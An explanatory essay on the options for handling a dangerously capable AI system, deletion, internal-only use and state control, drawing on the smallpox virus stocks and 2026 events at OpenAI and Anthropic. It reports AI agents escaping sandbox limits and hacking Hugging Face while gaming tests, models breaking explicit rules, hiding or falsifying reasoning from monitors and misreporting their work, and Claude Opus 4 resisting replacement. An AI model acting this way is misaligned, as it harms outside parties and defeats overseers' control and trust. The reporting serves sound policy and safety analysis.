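# Destroy, keep secret or place under state control: what to do with a dangerously capable AI system

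## The choice and what it depends on

A dangerously capable AI system is one that could cause or enable mass harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways nobody can control. The company, state agency or small group that holds such a system has to decide whether to destroy it, keep it secret, give a few chosen users access, hand it to a government or submit it to outside oversight.

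Until early 2026, the question of what to do with a dangerously capable AI system came up mostly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions and in speculative scenarios, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. It became practical in April, when the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, asked whether models this capable should be released to the public at all or stay under government control. He saw no easy answer, because such a model is both a weapon and a piece of business software.

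### What the holder has

The most valuable item is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Developers store them as files, and anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model. The weights of a large model take up several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Those of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a setup for Kimi K3 with 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips), and a leaner one with at least eight of Nvidia's top accelerators. A thief who copies the weights therefore gets the finished product, but most thieves could not use it, whereas a state or a large company could.

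The training code and data are files too, and someone could copy them in the same way, though the thief would still have to pay for the training run. Even companies that publish their weights usually keep the code and data private, and AI Central notes that outsiders cannot independently reproduce what the model can do without them. A holder who wants to get rid of a system but erases only the weights can still use the code and data to train it again.

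Know-how is harder to protect, since much of it is in the heads of staff and in their daily messages. In October 2026, *AI #192*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reported that red teamers (friendly attackers who test security) had got into Anthropic's internal Slack through weaknesses in other companies' software. His earlier *AI #190* reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in, by sending it large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that the Chinese company Z.ai had built its model GLM-5.2 this way from two American ones, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. A system that stays secret is largely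 safe from distillation because rivals can't send it questions.

Computing power consists of chips in buildings, so nobody can copy it. The chips are probably the easiest of the holder's assets for a government to find and seize. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. A developer that cannot buy chips can still rent computing power. Chinese companies rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes.

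### Two kinds of danger

People may use the system to do harm, and the system itself may act against the wishes of the people who hold it, for instance by breaking its instructions or getting around limits on its access. Both problems appeared, in a small way, when the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) gives the results. Irregular set the model 13 offensive hacking scenarios. It refused none and completed three, moving from machine to machine through simulated networks and writing its own tools to extract the data. In another test, Irregular explicitly forbade the model to output code it remembered from training, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way.

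Irregular advised that the better a model is at attacking computers, the more seriously its operators should take any misbehaviour. A holder cannot easily dismiss that advice, even though cheating in a test falls far short of escaping human control.

The distinction matters because some options address only one of the dangers. Denying outsiders access to the system prevents them from misusing it, as long as the security holds. But the system still runs, perhaps with access to the holder's own code and computers, so it could still act on its own, and the holder could still misuse it.

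### The options

Shutdown stops the system from running but leaves its weights intact. The holder can restart it, possibly within hours, and so can anyone who has a stolen copy. Deletion erases every copy of the weights, so someone would have to train the system again to bring it back.

With internal-only use, the holder runs the system for its own work and gives outsiders no access. AI companies did this well before Mythos, though only temporarily. Acharya and Delaney pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could earn a gold-medal score in the most prestigious student mathematics competition, but would not release it for months. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently.

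Controlled access lets selected outsiders use the system on the holder's terms, without receiving the weights. The holder can monitor their use and cut them off. The holder can also add safeguards, which are filters and training that make the model refuse or redirect dangerous requests. Users sometimes get past these safeguards with inputs called jailbreaks.

The Cairo Review sets out state control in stages. The mildest is visibility, in which developers report incidents and large computing clusters and let officials test their models. Under conditional permission, officials have a say over who may use a model and whether the developer may publish its weights. Under operational integration, the developer does classified work in secure facilities and the state directs some of its computing capacity. The final stage is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or direct command.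 Before that point, the state can gain control step by step through contracts, licences, security rules and pressure while the company stays in private hands, a process known as soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review argued in 2026 that this was already under way in the United States. It also suggested focusing less on the word "nationalisation" and more on precise questions, such as who has custody of the system and who decides on its release.

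Under public oversight, people outside the holder's organisation, such as regulators, courts or independent examiners, can inspect the system and, where the law is strong enough, order changes or a shutdown. Ball favours a network of private organisations that check developers' safety claims, because he thinks a licensing agency would concentrate too much power over too broad a technology. Oversight can also be international. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for a body that might include China.

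A holder who destroys the system, keeps it secret or places it under state control decides against wide release, which means letting anyone use it. A company that sells access over the internet can withdraw that access later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Anyone can download and alter a model released this way, known as an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

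There is still a serious case for wide release, because defenders need good tools as much as attackers do and a cautious company may refuse to help them. Axios reports that the software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. But researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, showed that a free download can also help attackers. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

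### Five questions

Five questions help to tell the options apart.

- How much time does the option buy before someone else has a similar system?
- Can the holder keep the system from leaking, through theft or careless staff, and from escaping by its own actions?
- Could the holder misuse it, against rivals, customers or citizens?
- Who can check what the holder does, and who can remove the holder if the answer is bad?
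- Can the holder, or anyone else, reverse the choice later? A shutdown is easy to undo. Publication of the weights is impossible to undo.

An option that does well on one of these can do badly on another. If only twenty people have access to a system, there are fewer ways for it to leak, but also fewer people who would notice if the holder began to use it for something terrible. Gaining time also helps little unless somebody uses it. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare.

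### Replication lag

The replication lag is the time until someone else has a system of equal ability. Nobody can measure it directly for a secret system, so analysts usually use the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models as a proxy.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones overall. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and 93 days before Raschka's count on December 3. Because the lag is measured up to the day of the count, it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open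 model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, compares models on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only hacking and related skills. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160, while the best closed model had reached 171. GLM-5.3's score falls between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

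Open models sometimes catch up faster in hacking than in other skills. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025, but similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it lagged by about six months overall and four in cyber, the reverse of the order above. AISI's tests of the same model gave a lag of four months on short, separate hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. A holder planning around the lag should probably assume three to seven months and expect that range to change. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could push Chinese models to nine months behind.

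All these figures compare public models, so they can understate the lag behind an unreleased one. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a finished model private for six months and an open model matches it three months after its release, the public lag is three months but the real lag is nine. A single model can also jump well ahead of the rest. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, and AISI cautioned that its own figures do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. In June, Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the question of withholding Mythos moot. That seems to have been premature, since in October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 was still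 five points below it on Epoch's cyber index.

The lag can also be much shorter than the public figures suggest, because the next developer to match the system may be another closed company. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scored only three points lower on the same index. A company that deletes its system may find that a competitor already has a similar one, perhaps also in secret. If the weights are stolen, the lag for the thief is close to zero.

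Once the lag has run out, what happens depends on who wants to use the model. Small groups are limited by hardware. According to figures from the nonprofit Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. For those who can run or rent the larger models, the ability gets cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

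Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allows. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be before they felt safe using it to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

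## Destroying it: the smallpox virus stocks, and what deleting an AI model would do

Deleting an AI system is the most drastic option its holder has, and developers have almost no experience of it. The best precedent is in public health, where governments have argued since the 1980s about whether to destroy the last samples of the smallpox virus.

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to *Smallpox*, an overview by the World Health Organization (WHO). The last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories still had samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and in the mid-1980s WHO gathered all the known samples in two places. One stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is now at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Siberia.

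### Four decades of postponement

A WHO committee first recommended destroying the smallpox virus stocks in 1986. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes the delays that followed. In 1990 a new expert committee proposed a deadline of the end of 1993, which passed after scientists raised public health and research concerns. In 1994 the committee proposed June 1995. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) reports that the experts were unanimous this time because a review had concluded that the risk of a release outweighed the benefits of keeping the virus. WHO's Executive Board still postponed the decision. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, made up of all WHO's member states, moved the date to June 30, 1999, with American support, and reserved the final decision for itself.

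Few governments seemed to object to destruction. When WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998, only 79 answered, but 74 of those were in favour and just one was against. The experts, meanwhile, had become more divided. In January 1999 five of the nine committee members still wanted the virus destroyed by June, two wanted to destroy it eventually and review the matter in five years, and two wanted to keep it in case unforeseen scientific uses emerged. That May the Assembly allowed the two laboratories to keep their stocks until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it dropped the deadline, describing the extension as temporary and calling for a new date once research had advanced far enough for members to agree on one.

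The World Health Assembly has not agreed on a deadline for destroying the virus since. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans its next review for 2029 or sooner, up to 36 years after the first deadline.

In 2026 both laboratories still hold the virus, but the United States has left WHO, which oversees the stocks. It completed its withdrawal on January 22. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from political influence. In a March letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), twenty senators asked whether the government would still recognise WHO's inspection of the American stock. They also asked how CDC would confirm that Russia was meeting its obligations, since CDC staff had previously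 taken part in inspections there.

WHO (2026) reports that its inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory from April 27 to May 1 and found nothing that needed immediate correction. They had visited VECTOR the previous November. These visits are supposed to happen every two years, but WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023.

### Reasons to destroy and reasons to keep

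People who want the virus destroyed point out that an accident or theft could release it into a world that stopped routine vaccination decades ago. They also doubt that researchers still need it. WHO's own advisory committee gave their position some support in 2018, in conclusions reported in *Smallpox eradication* (WHO, 2019). Most members thought that developers no longer needed live virus for new vaccines beyond those already under study, and the committee was divided about diagnostic tests. But a majority still saw a need for live virus in drug development, especially for a second drug that would work differently from tecovirimat, which American regulators had approved that July as the first smallpox treatment.

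The case for a second drug has since become stronger. WHO's *Progress reports* mention rare cases in which the virus that causes mpox, a related disease, became resistant to tecovirimat in patients on long courses of the drug. Mpox also gave the research a new purpose, because many countries used smallpox vaccines and drugs against it when it spread worldwide in 2022. In January 2024, the head of WHO's emergencies programme told the Executive Board that WHO had been under pressure before that outbreak to reduce or stop its work on this family of viruses. A holder who decided in 2019 that the stocks were no longer useful would have had good reasons but would have been at least partly wrong.

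At that meeting, according to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024), the American representative wanted to destroy the virus only once the world was ready for an outbreak and research no longer required it. That condition is hard to meet because nobody has defined how ready the world must be. Russia wanted more research with live virus. Thailand favoured destruction and proposed that, in the meantime, the countries that wanted to keep the stocks should pay to supply poorer ones with cheap vaccines and treatments. The Assembly can recommend a date for destruction, but it cannot force the United States or Russia, which hold the stocks, to comply.

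#### The forgotten vials

Another argument for keeping the virus is that someone else may have it too. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Draft Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel Supplement to Appendices E F* describes how, on July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration investigator was in a cold storage room on the NIH campus, deciding which equipment to move to a new site. CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab* reported at the time that vials labelled "variola", apparently from the 1950s, were in an unused part of the room.

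WHO counted 16 suspect vials. Six contained smallpox DNA, and the virus in all six was still viable. Scientists sequenced the samples, which included one previously unknown strain, and then destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. NIH promised to search all its laboratories, but the virologist Peter Jahrling doubted that this would be conclusive, saying "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it" (Reardon, 2014, *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*).

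So hidden stocks did exist as late as 2014, in a country that had supposedly handed everything over. That does not show that the official stocks are worth keeping. Those stocks did not help anyone find the vials, and the main defence against an outbreak from a forgotten vial is vaccine, which manufacturers make from a different and much milder virus. WHO estimated in 2019 that the world had 600 to 700 million doses. The find is a better argument for stockpiling vaccine and developing new drugs than for keeping live virus, except where drug developers need the virus for testing.

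#### The horsepox synthesis

In 2017 news outlets reported that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have vanished from nature, using DNA made to order by a company. Horsepox does not harm people. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* put the cost at about $100,000 plus labour, and Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn* reported that the work took six months. Evans, who sat on a WHO committee that reviews smallpox research, said he and others had been telling WHO for years that this was possible.

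Koblentz (2017), in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, judged that synthesizing horsepox had brought the return of smallpox one step closer. The size of that step depends on who might try. The geneticist Paul Keim said in CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion* that nobody could do such work in a garage, but that a rogue government easily could. Noyce and Evans (2018), who made the virus, accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that synthesis undermines the strategy of keeping the smallpox virus locked up in two places. They added that the work still takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have, and that DNA companies screen orders for dangerous sequences.

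Destroying the smallpox stocks in 1996 or 1999 would have removed the samples but not the genetic sequence needed to synthesize the virus. Scientists had published complete smallpox genomes by 1994, partly to preserve the information before the planned destruction. All nine experts who met in 1999 also agreed to keep cloned smallpox DNA whatever happened to the live virus. *Smallpox eradication*, by the People's Health Movement, a campaign network that wants the stocks destroyed, mistakenly claims that nobody had sequenced the virus by 1996, and argues that destroying it then would have prevented today's risk from synthesis.

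Synthesis makes destroying the stocks less useful, since a capable state could make the virus again. It also makes destruction less of a loss to research, because scientists who found in ten years that they needed live virus could probably recreate it, provided that WHO lifted its ban on such attempts. Destruction would still remove the easiest route to an outbreak, a finished sample that a thief or a careless worker could carry out of the building.

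### What deletion would do for an AI model

A model's weights roughly correspond to the smallpox vials, and the training code, data and staff's knowledge to the genome. The comparison is imperfect, because an escaped virus spreads by itself, while weights do nothing until someone runs them. But it still helps show what a holder would have to do to destroy a model, and what the holder would gain.

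#### Finding and erasing every copy

A large model usually exists in more than one place. During training, the software regularly saves a snapshot of the weights in case of a crash, and a late snapshot may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Each data centre that runs the model needs its own copy. Engineers make compressed versions that fit on fewer chips, and variants trained further for particular jobs. Automatic backups duplicate much of this. The holder may have given a copy to a cloud company or a government testing centre. It must also decide what to do about smaller models that it trained on the large model's answers, which are not copies but have some of its abilities.

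Ordinary deletion is not enough, because a computer often just marks a deleted file's space as free and leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them. If the model's holder has encrypted every stored copy and kept the keys in a guarded device, it can destroy the keys and make all those copies useless at once, including forgotten backups. WHO had no equivalent method for smallpox. Destroying the keys does not affect any copy that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere, for example an engineer who wanted to run an experiment.

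#### Proving that none is left

Destroying material is easier than proving that none is left. WHO staff and other witnesses watched South Africa destroy its fragments of smallpox DNA in January 2014. For the main stocks, the 1999 experts wanted the head of state, rather than the country's most senior health official, to sign the certificate of destruction. Such procedures establish that particular material is gone and make someone answerable for saying so, but they cannot establish that no other material exists. The vials at NIH were found a few months after the South African ceremony.

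Computer scientists have developed a digital equivalent of witnessing destruction, called a proof of secure erasure. An inspector sends a storage device enough random data to fill it, then asks for a reply that the device can compute only if it has stored all of that data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that replies correctly has no room left for its old contents. The proof covers only that one device, whose storage capacity the inspector must know, and cannot show whether copies exist elsewhere.

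Theft is also harder to notice than it would be with a virus sample, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors could check records of large data transfers, interview staff, and monitor large clusters of chips afterwards. Running a large model at any scale takes a lot of hardware, so hidden use is probably easier to detect than hidden storage. Inspectors could then say with some confidence that nobody is running the model, though this would not show that nobody has a copy.

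#### The recipe

Even if the holder erased every copy, the people who trained the model would still know which methods worked and which failed, so a second attempt would probably be quicker and cheaper than the first. Erasing the training code and data would slow them down, but a company uses much of the same code and data for its other models, and few companies would give up their whole business to get rid of one product.

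The need for skill that Noyce and Evans described keeps amateurs from building a virus, but it gives less protection against rebuilding a deleted AI model, because the developer's own staff have the skill and can take it to another employer. If the company announced that it had deleted a model for being too dangerous, every competitor would also learn that such a model is possible. Similarly, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was less troubled by the horsepox work itself than by the publicity, which might give ideas to people who would otherwise never have known about it.

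#### What the holder loses

A model that can find flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them, and deleting the model ends both uses. Deletion also destroys evidence. If the model has misbehaved, researchers with the weights can rerun the incident, change one detail at a time, look inside the model for the cause and check whether a new monitoring system would have caught the misbehavior. With only the transcripts, they can read what happened but can't test their explanations.

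The smallpox experts partly solved this problem. Besides the cloned DNA, they all agreed to keep virus that radiation had killed, because laboratories needed it for diagnostic tests. An AI developer could likewise keep logs, test results and training records. But there is no accepted equivalent of killed virus, which would be a form of the weights that researchers could study in full but nobody could run. The closest substitute is to encrypt the weights and split the key among several custodians, so that none of them can restore the model alone. This is a well-guarded shutdown, since the custodians could still agree to restart the system.

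#### How much time the holder gains

The holder has to weigh these losses against the time it gains, which depends on the replication lag. If a rival is five months behind, and thieves stole the weights today and passed them on, the rival would jump forward five months. A theft two months from now would move it forward three months, and a theft after five months would gain it nothing. For this rival, that jump is the only harm from theft that deletion prevents. A similar calculation applies to criminals who could never train a model themselves but can download an open-weight one.

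A holder who deleted the system would lose the chance to use it during those five months to prepare defences. If the rival is also less careful, deletion may leave the same dangerous ability in worse hands and the world less prepared for it. I think this is the main reason deletion looks unattractive for most of the systems that companies have worried about so far, and it has little to do with whether those systems are safe.

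### When deletion is still worth it

The case for deletion is stronger if the holder is far ahead. If others are three years behind, a single theft could give the thief three years of progress, which deletion would prevent. Such a lead is most plausible when the dangerous ability came from an unexpected discovery that few people know about. The case is also stronger if the ability has little defensive value. A model whose only unusual ability is designing pathogens is easier to give up than one that finds security flaws, because defenders can fix software much faster than they can vaccinate a population.

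Deletion also makes sense when the holder cannot contain the system. If the holder's security is so weak that theft is likely, every month of storage adds to the risk. If the model keeps getting around its limits, shutting it down deals with the immediate danger, and deleting it also protects against a restart by an intruder, new management or a government that takes over the company. But once the model has copied itself to outside computers, deleting the holder's copies leaves the outside ones in place and deprives investigators of the best means of studying the model.

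Anyone who holds a dangerous model and might want to delete it should decide early on the conditions for doing so. The smallpox stocks have survived on "temporary" extensions since 1999, and at each review somebody had a reason to keep them, sometimes a good one. A company that has spent billions on a model, and whose staff and customers rely on it, will find reasons to keep it more easily than WHO found reasons to keep the virus.

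### What regulators and developers have done

No developer is known to have deleted a model because it was dangerous. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer can shelve a model without erasing its weights.

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models, mostly because of where the training data came from. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began doing so in 2019. It reasons that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, and a model trained on the data is part of that benefit.

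| Company | Date | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | December 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | January 2021, final in May | Using customers' photos for face recognition without proper consent | Face recognition models and algorithms built with the photos |
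| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | March 2022 | Collecting children's data through its Kurbo app without parents' consent | The data and algorithms built on it |
| Ring | May 2023 | Letting staff view customers' private videos and using videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid | December 2023 | Running face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and algorithms built on them |

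The Rite Aid order comes closest to requiring deletion because of harm, since the FTC objected to what the system did to people in shops, but that harm was far less severe than the kind at issue here. All five orders concerned fairly specialised systems, and Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt. The FTC also relied heavily on the companies' word. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This requirement gives a company a strong reason to be honest about the copies it knows of, but doesn't help it find copies it has forgotten.

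Copyright holders have asked courts for the same remedy. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to have models trained on its articles destroyed. In its $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded but kept its models.

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It would still withdraw old models from service, but would first interview them about their development and record any preferences they expressed about future models.

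Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping old models. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. Keeping them may also improve safety, because a model that expects to be preserved may have less reason to resist being switched off. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against its own replacement, and it sometimes took harmful steps when the scenario left it no acceptable way to prevent being replaced. The last reason, which Anthropic described as the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, and replacement might affect them. Nobody knows whether this is so, but storing the files costs little and deleting them can't be undone, so a small chance may be enough to justify keeping them.

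The safety argument complicates any plan to delete a system that will not stay within its limits, because that system is the most likely to resist if it learns of the plan. But preserving the weights leaves them at risk of theft for as long as the company lasts, and Thailand and others have a similar objection to keeping the smallpox stocks in Atlanta and Siberia. Anthropic's promise would allow it to delete a model that it found too dangerous during training and never released or put to significant use.

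## Keeping it inside the company: OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models

A company that has trained a model it considers too dangerous to sell rarely wants to delete it. Staff can still use it for research, and the company can release it later if the safeguards improve. Between July and November 2026, incidents and disclosures at OpenAI and Anthropic showed outsiders in detail what can go wrong when a company keeps such a model to itself.

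### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents, with many copies running at once and each using software tools to carry out its own task. OpenAI intended many of them to have no internet access or contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, the leaders of the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Staff repaired the faults they knew about, and testing resumed.

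OpenAI then tested the models on 898 hacking tasks, using weaker safeguards than its public products have in order to measure the most the models could do. Over several days in July, agents looking for answers to the test broke into outside services. They got furthest at Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. An unreleased model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

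Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Hugging Face also reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day its staff worked out that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents.

Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the models' earlier cheating, and that they rarely gave up on a task. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the right answer, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading software would require more.

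In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. By preserving the weights, the company kept evidence that deletion would have destroyed. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

### A slowdown, a suspension and a cancelled release

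On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on the company's risk scale. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring to many more internal runs, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the runs being monitored. thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

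On September 20, an agent in training was looking for information about a person and questioned a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no live internet access. La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) reports that the new monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later, and someone picked up the alert three minutes after that. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had been active for more than a week before an alarm exposed them. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls a failed kill switch. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told staff who received its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was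 in that class, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, on the news site India.com, quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. During the suspension, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

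On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was not the model that had reached the chatbot, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to do things the user never allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at asking permission.

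Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, concluded that OpenAI had simply declined to ship a faulty product. That seems right. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, in mid-November, so the cancellation shows that a developer will give up a launch over safety. It is much weaker evidence of whether a developer would give up a highly profitable model for years.

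### The debate among staff

By November, some employees were asking whether their companies should stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

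The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted to reserve future models for internal use, perhaps while selling products based on them in fields such as science and business. A third group wanted the companies to stop training new models, arguing that a model can be dangerous before anyone decides whether to release it. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of that argument, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

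The sources were anonymous, and the report does not describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious the failures were. OpenAI had already published similar failures under its own name, which makes the report more credible. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* included responses from two members of Congress. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

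### What internal-only use prevents

The main benefit of keeping a model internal is that customers cannot misuse it. In September, according to CBS News, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had stopped an Iran-linked group that wanted help targeting American naval forces. A company with a public model has to catch every such user, including those who have found a jailbreak, while a company with an internal model has to watch only its own staff and contractors.

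Rivals also cannot copy the model by distillation. They may still learn something from results the company publishes, but they would learn much less from a finished proof or piece of software than from millions of answers to their own questions.

Internal use can also work as a final stage of testing, exposing faults before customers encounter them. In July, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) described another OpenAI model, which could work for long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of staff under monitoring. This revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, so the company halted access, added new tests and restored limited use.

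### What it leaves

#### Theft and escape

Keeping a model secret does not prevent the theft of its weights. The July agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a skilled human intruder might have been able to exploit the same weaknesses. After the breach, OpenAI said it was tightening access to model weights. If someone steals an unreleased model, outside defenders will have had no chance to prepare for it.

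Escape is a serious risk even when a model is used only internally, because a company has good reasons to give an internal model fewer safeguards than a public one. Researchers want to see its full abilities, and filters get in the way. Before the July breach, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and its monitoring did not yet cover every training and test run in which models used tools. Keeping the main model unreleased did not protect Hugging Face.

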